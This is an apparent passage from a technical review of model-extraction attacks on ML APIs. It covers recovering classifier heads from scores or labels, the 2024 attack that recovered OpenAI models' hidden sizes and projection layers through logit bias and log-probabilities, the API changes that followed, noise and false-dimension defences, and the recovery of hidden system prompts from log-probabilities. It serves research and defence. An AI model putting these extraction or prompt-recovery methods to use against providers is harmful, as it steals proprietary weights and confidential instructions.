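The forgeries succeeded even with poor copies, because the attacker only needs to know which changes to an image raise the score. In the three-class test described earlier, Yao also solved for the head from 128 full answers. The copy's scores were off by 0.003, far more than with 2,048 answers, yet every forgery succeeded. Reselling the classifier or reproducing its probabilities requires a better copy than fooling it does.

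Abstaining was the only restriction that stopped the forgeries on these two heads. A third tool, an existing CLIP-based detector, still accepted 9% of them. A tool that abstains rejects borderline images, so forgeries face a stricter test. The drop to zero on the two heads may therefore be due more to that stricter test than to any lack of information in the answers.

### Top-K answers

A top-K output gives scores only for the K most likely classes. Each pair of classes that the API returns together still gives one exact equation, because the normalising term cancels between them. If the API never returns a class, each query shows only that the class's probability is no higher than the lowest one returned.

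If the API omits only one class, you can find its probability by subtracting the others from 1. The top probability therefore gives all the probabilities in a two-class model, as do the top two in a three-class model. This works only if the API returns true probabilities and does not rescale the visible ones to add up to 1.

With more classes, hiding some of them mostly means the attacker needs more queries. An answer that lists K classes gives K − 1 independent equations, and the head has (m − 1)(n + 1) unknown differences. For a classifier with 101 classes on BERT-base, top-5 answers require at least 19,225 texts, compared with 769 for complete answers. The attacker can link two classes that never appear together through a third class that appears with each. Rare classes are the main obstacle, but an attacker who knows what a class means can write texts that bring it into the top five.

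The vocabulary of a generative language model is far larger. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much uncertainty about the model's output distribution remains after a single top-K answer. Their main test model was Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with a 151,936-token vocabulary, which they had fine-tuned on school mathematics. They measured this uncertainty as the greatest possible distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between two distributions that both fit the answer. If the API returns true log-probabilities, this distance is essentially the total probability of the tokens outside the top K, which averaged 0.176 at K = 20. If it returns only relative scores, that total is also unknown, and the average distance rises to 0.908.

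Knowing the base model can reduce the second figure. The attacker assumes that fine-tuning raised no hidden token's logit by more than some margin, which rules out high scores for tokens that were unlikely under the base model. The uncertainty fell from 0.908 to 0.492 with a margin of 1, and to 0.752 with a margin of 5. But the attacker can't check the assumption on hidden tokens, and for this model even a margin of 5 was too small at 21% of positions.

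These limits apply to each answer separately. Algebraic extraction combines answers, so a class hidden in one can appear in another. Once the attacker has the head, they can compute the hidden probabilities. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that attacks using structure shared across answers may get past their limits.

They also found that hiding scores did little to prevent copying when the model still returned text. Fine-tuning had raised their model's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 4.0% to 44.6%, and they measured how much of that gain a copy could recover. Copies trained on top-K scores for the same kind of problems recovered 12%, hardly more than the 8% recovered by a control trained without any of the model's answers. Copies trained on full logits recovered 56%, and those trained on 2,000 of the model's written solutions recovered 96%. On a programming task, top-K scores (46%)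 worked as well as full logits (44%), and generated text recovered the whole gain.

### Labels only

From a label, the attacker learns which logit is highest but not by how much. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that adding the same function to every logit leaves every label the same, and so does multiplying every logit by the same positive number. Adding the function also leaves the probabilities the same, but multiplying can change them, so an attacker who sees only labels can't recover the classifier's confidence. If the attacker in the worked example doubled all the recovered weights and biases, every label would stay the same, but the probability of class 2 at the embedding (2, 3) would rise from 96.7% to 99.9%.

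Up to that scale, labels can in principle determine a linear head. Each label gives inequalities, and texts near the boundary between two classes make them tight. For an image classifier on a known encoder, the attacker could blend two images with different labels and search for the mixture at which the label flips from class i to class j. The two logits are equal there, so

(aᵢ − aⱼ)·y + (bᵢ − bⱼ) = 0,

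which is a linear equation again. With n well-spread points of this kind, the attacker has the relative weights and bias of the two classes up to a common factor. Words don't allow such fine adjustment, so an attacker on a text classifier would have to make do with many inequalities.

Recent label-only attacks address a harder problem, in which every layer is secret, but they assume an attacker with much more control, who may submit any list of real numbers as input. Ito and colleagues extracted networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, trained on small pictures of digits or clothing. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs, which were random numbers rather than pictures.

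Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, recovered parts of larger networks. They recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, an early image classifier, with errors of at most about 10⁻¹¹, using 12.65 hours and about 2.1 billion queries. The queries would cost about $1.9 million at the price per query that Krishna and colleagues paid to copy a sentiment classifier. In a network with four hidden layers of 64 units, they recovered the first two layers up to the sign of each unit, and 26 units of the third.

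*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that a single unit that is almost always active can block the attack, and that finding an input that makes such a unit inactive becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper. None of these attacks works unmodified on a text classifier, because a text API accepts words instead of arbitrary numbers and BERT does not use ReLU units. Their query counts are also of little use for estimating how many queries it takes to recover a head, because an attacker who knows the encoder has only one layer left to find.

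### What the restrictions cost honest users

As Tramèr and colleagues noted, an API has to remain useful to honest applications, and some of those need confidence scores. Rounding to two decimals does little harm if the user only wants to know whether a review is probably positive. It does more harm if the user screens millions of messages for something rare, because probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.004 both become 0.00 and the user can no longer rank them. Top-K answers are a problem for anyone interested in a class that rarely comes first. With labels alone, users can't set their own threshold or send doubtful cases to a person. An API that abstains flags the doubtful cases but gives no answer for them.

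Deliberately distorting the probabilities can also make the original classifier less accurate. *ADS-C* (2026), which applies to classifiers a defence against copying designed for language models, proposes that a useful defence should lower the copy's accuracy more than the original's, ideally by a wide margin. The adapted defence failed this test on overconfident classifiers, because weak distortion had no effect and strong distortion lowered the original's accuracy too much. The right strength is also hard to choose, because the harm to a copy depends on the model's architecture. *Caliber* (2026) notes that earlier defences of this kind require owners to set the strength by hand for each model, which is impractical for a service with hundreds of models.

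## From classifier heads to the projection layers of production language models

To solve for a classifier's head, the attacker needs the embeddings that enter it, which a public encoder provides. Companies such as OpenAI keep their whole language model private, so an outsider can't compute what enters the last layer. In their 2024 paper on production models, Carlini and colleagues still recovered much of that layer, using a method they describe as "quite similar" to that of Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues. Both methods apply linear algebra to a model's answers, but the 2024 method relies on the shape of the last layer instead of known inputs.

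A generative language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a transformer turns the text so far into a hidden state, a vector of h numbers that corresponds to the classifier's embedding. The projection layer is a matrix W with l rows and h columns that turns the hidden state into one logit for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. The head of a sentiment classifier on BERT-base turns 768 numbers into 2, while the projection layer of LLaMA 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000.

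### Finding the hidden size

Suppose that the API returns raw logits. Write the hidden states for several prompts as the columns of a matrix H, and the logits as the columns of Q. Then

W H = Q.

An attacker targeting a classifier knows H and Q and can solve for the weights, but one targeting a production language model knows only Q. However, every column of Q is a weighted sum of the h columns of W, so the columns of Q lie in a subspace of at most h dimensions, however large the vocabulary is.

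Take a toy model with four tokens and h = 2, in which the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The attacker sees only the right-hand column of this table:

| Hidden state | Logits of tokens 1 to 4 |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, −1 |
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 2 |
| (2, −1) | 2, −1, 1, 3 |

The last answer is the middle one minus the top one. Every later answer will also be a weighted sum of the top two, so the attacker can conclude that h is 2 without knowing any of the hidden states.

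The attacker applies a singular value decomposition (SVD) to thousands of slightly rounded answers. The SVD finds perpendicular directions along which the answers vary and gives each a singular value, which measures the amount of variation. In exact arithmetic, h singular values would be above zero and the rest would be zero. Rounding makes the rest tiny instead, so the attacker finds h by looking for the sharpest relative drop from one value to the next. The attacker needs slightly more than h answers, each with the logits of only slightly more than h tokens.

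Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models and got the right size, or one less, for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because of the weak directions described earlier.

### Recovering W up to an unknown matrix

In the toy example, the attacker can take the top two answers as the columns of a guess, W̃, whose rows are (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (−1, 2). Combined with the hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), this guess reproduces all three answers. It is related to the true matrix by

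W̃ = W G,

where the columns of G are (1, 2) and (3, 1), the first two hidden states. An attacker who knew those hidden states could multiply W̃ by the inverse of G and get W exactly, which is the 2021 calculation. Without them, G could be any invertible 2×2 matrix. For real models the SVD builds W̃ from all the answers, which is more accurate, but an unknown h×h matrix still remains.

For LLaMA 7B, W has about 131 million entries and G, the unknown part, has about 17 million, roughly an eighth as many. An attacker can in principle halve the unknown part. Most transformers normalise the hidden state before the projection layer, which places all hidden states on a sphere. W turns that sphere into an ellipsoid, and fitting the ellipsoid to the answers determines G up to a rotation or reflection. However, the fit needs about h²/2 complete answers, or 2.1 million for a model with h = 2,048, and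 the computing time can grow as the sixth power of h. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this method only on Pythia-14M, a very small open model.

No query can reveal the remaining rotation, because the owner could rotate every hidden state and adjust W and the layers below to compensate without changing any of the answers. Carlini and colleagues prove this for the common transformer designs.

### The two methods compared

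| | Classifier head (2021) | Projection layer (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | The frozen encoder, and so every embedding | Nothing about the model's weights |
| Shape required | Any number of classes | More tokens than hidden dimensions |
| Complete answers needed | n + 1 | Slightly more than h |
| Recovered | The head's relative weights and biases | The hidden size, and W times an unknown matrix |
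| Remaining ambiguity | A shift common to all classes | The same shift, and an invertible h×h matrix |
| Result | A working copy of the classifier | One layer of a model that is otherwise missing |

The 2024 method gives an attacker no new information about a head with three classes and 768-dimensional embeddings. Three logits can vary in at most three dimensions, so the SVD gives 3, which the attacker already knew from the number of classes. The logits don't narrow down the weights either. For any 3×768 matrix with independent rows, some embedding produces any given set of three logits, so the attacker can't rule out any such matrix without knowing something about the embeddings.

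The same reasoning explains why top-K answers protect a private generative model much better than a head on a public encoder. With a private model, each new prompt adds h unknowns, the entries of its hidden state, but a top-20 answer gives only 19 equations. The unknowns therefore outnumber the equations however many prompts the attacker sends, and the attacker learns almost nothing about W except that the missing tokens scored lower. With a public encoder, the embeddings are known, so a new prompt adds equations but no unknowns.

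### Results on OpenAI's models

In 2023, production APIs returned log-probabilities for the top few tokens rather than complete logits. Some also offered a logit bias, which lets users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, for example to ban a word. Outsiders could combine the two to rebuild the full logits over many queries. Carlini and colleagues write in a post about their work that they had the idea for the attack in 2020 but realized only in October 2023 that it would work on these APIs. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

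With OpenAI's permission, they tested five of its models:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Error in W | Cost of extracting W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

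OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the two GPT-3.5 models. The error in W is the root-mean-square difference between the extracted weights and the true ones, after choosing the h×h matrix that best aligns them. An outsider could not do this alignment, because it requires the true weights. In the tests on open models, a randomly initialised matrix had an error of about 2 × 10⁻², some 30 to 40 times the error in W.

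An attacker can also use the answers to infer whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm, a common alternative that skips LayerNorm's centering step. LayerNorm removes a dimension, so the dimension count drops by one when the attacker subtracts the average answer from each one. With RMSNorm, the count stays the same. The count fell for ada and babbage, which Carlini and colleagues took as a sign that both use LayerNorm.

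Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness and published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden size. They collected nearly 6,000 complete answers from a later version of the model, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, because hidden sizes are usually powers of two and corrupted answers could have added some 500 spurious dimensions.

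The guess of 4,096 is plausible but less certain than such an exact figure may seem. Hidden sizes are often not powers of two: babbage-002 has 1,536 and GPT-2 XL has 1,600. A size of 4,608, three times 1,536, would fit the raw measurement without assuming any corrupted answers. Finlayson and colleagues also inferred that the model probably had around 7 billion active parameters, because most known models with a hidden size of 4,096 do. That estimate therefore depends on the same guess.

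### What the APIs expose now

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited the use of logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user reported that the bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the returned log-probabilities. The attack is now more expensive but still possible, because the chosen tokens carry some information about the logits. The researchers estimated that access to both settings together had made the attack about ten times cheaper.

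As of October 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* still lists both settings, with a logit bias from −100 to 100 and log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position. It notes that support varies by model, especially among newer reasoning models, but does not specify what the GPT-6 models accept. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported inconsistent results from earlier models. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned a log-probability for the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives often caused a server error. Other GPT-5 models rejected such requests.

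Google seems to have gone further by withdrawing log-probabilities from its newest models. In 2025 it published *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a guide to obtaining them from Gemini models. A year later, J_Kvt reported that the newest models no longer returned any, in a thread on Google's developer forum titled *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. A reply described this as intended for all 3.X models but did not mention Gemini 4. Google Cloud's reference pages still define a format for log-probabilities, so a documented feature may not work on every current model.

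Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, determined the number format of a model's logits from a single API call. Log-probabilities are logits that have all been shifted by the same amount, so they searched for a shift that turns the log-probabilities back into numbers that a given format can represent. They found 32-bit logits in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a 16-bit format in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

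Most of the models in the 2024 experiments have been retired or scheduled for shutdown. OpenAI had already deprecated ada and babbage when the paper appeared, and it scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo to shut down on 23 October 2026.

### Noise and false dimensions

An owner who keeps both settings can add noise to the logits, but this protects the weights better than the size. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, tested this on a toy model with h = 64 and logits of about unit scale. The SVD gave the right size at every noise level, from a standard deviation of 0.0001 to 1, while the error in W was about 0.036 times the standard deviation of the noise. Storing a model's weights at low precision also acts as a kind of noise, but Carlini and colleagues recovered the same size from LLaMA 7B after reducing it to 8 or 4 bits.

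The owner can instead hide the size by adding false dimensions. Carlini and colleagues attached extra columns to the projection matrix of GPT-2 Small and fed them random numbers scaled to barely affect the predictions. The model then appeared to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768.

### Why the method stops at one layer

The subspace method works because the projection layer expands h numbers into many more. The transformer blocks below it output vectors of the same width h, which can fill all h dimensions, so an SVD finds no smaller subspace. The blocks also contain non-linear steps, and Carlini and colleagues note in their post that one such step is enough to break the attack. The equations for known embeddings don't help either, because the attacker doesn't know the input to the block below.

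A further reason, from Khilar, is that many different lower layers give identical outputs. In a toy model, the block below the projection layer received inputs that varied in only 8 of 64 dimensions. Its first weight matrix had 2,048 entries, but 1,792 degrees of freedom had no effect on any output because they acted only on directions that the inputs never used. Khilar could also add two units that cancelled each other out, so even the block's width was impossible to determine.

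This shows that an attacker can't recover the original weights of such a block, but it doesn't rule out finding equivalent weights, which would be enough for a working copy. The 2024 attack succeeded even though it couldn't recover the projection layer's rotation. The 87.5% share of free parameters also follows directly from confining the inputs to an eighth of the dimensions, and a real model may use far more dimensions. The lack of a method for solving through the non-linear steps therefore seems the more important obstacle.

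An attacker may still learn something about the layer below. In another of Khilar's toy models, the hidden states spanned 40 dimensions but lay on a curved surface with only 8, much as a circle is a one-dimensional curve that spans two dimensions. The SVD gave 40, while estimates from small neighbourhoods of points gave 7 to 8, which revealed a narrow non-linear layer underneath.

### What a stolen projection layer is worth

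An attacker who recovers a classifier head has a complete working model, because they already have the encoder. Recovering a language model's projection layer gives them only a small part of the model. In LLaMA 7B, this layer holds about 2% of the parameters, and without the other 98% the attacker can't compute the hidden states it takes as input. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer. They suggest that it might make other attacks easier, but did not test this. The hidden size gives a competitor a rough idea of the model's scale, though a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token can be much larger than its hidden size suggests.

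The subspace has more uses than the weights. Finlayson and colleagues propose using it as a signature to check which model an API is running. An output from one training checkpoint of a small Pythia model fitted that checkpoint's subspace but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it. Customers could use this test to detect an unannounced update, or to catch a company selling access to an open model whose licence forbids it. The company could evade the licence check, however, by slightly fine-tuning the model. Finlayson and colleagues think these benefits outweigh the harm to providers.

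The subspace also reduces the data needed to uncover hidden prompts, the instructions that a company places before the user's text. Since about h log-probabilities determine all the others, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, needed only about 4,600 values per token for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, instead of 100,277. This let them feed many steps of a model's output into a second model trained to guess the prompt. On coding prompts given to Llama 2 Chat, an open model, the second model recovered 60% word for word, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. With only one step of output, it recovered about 3%. The attack does not require W, so a provider that guards its weights but still lets outsiders work out log-probabilities for thousands of tokens remains exposed.
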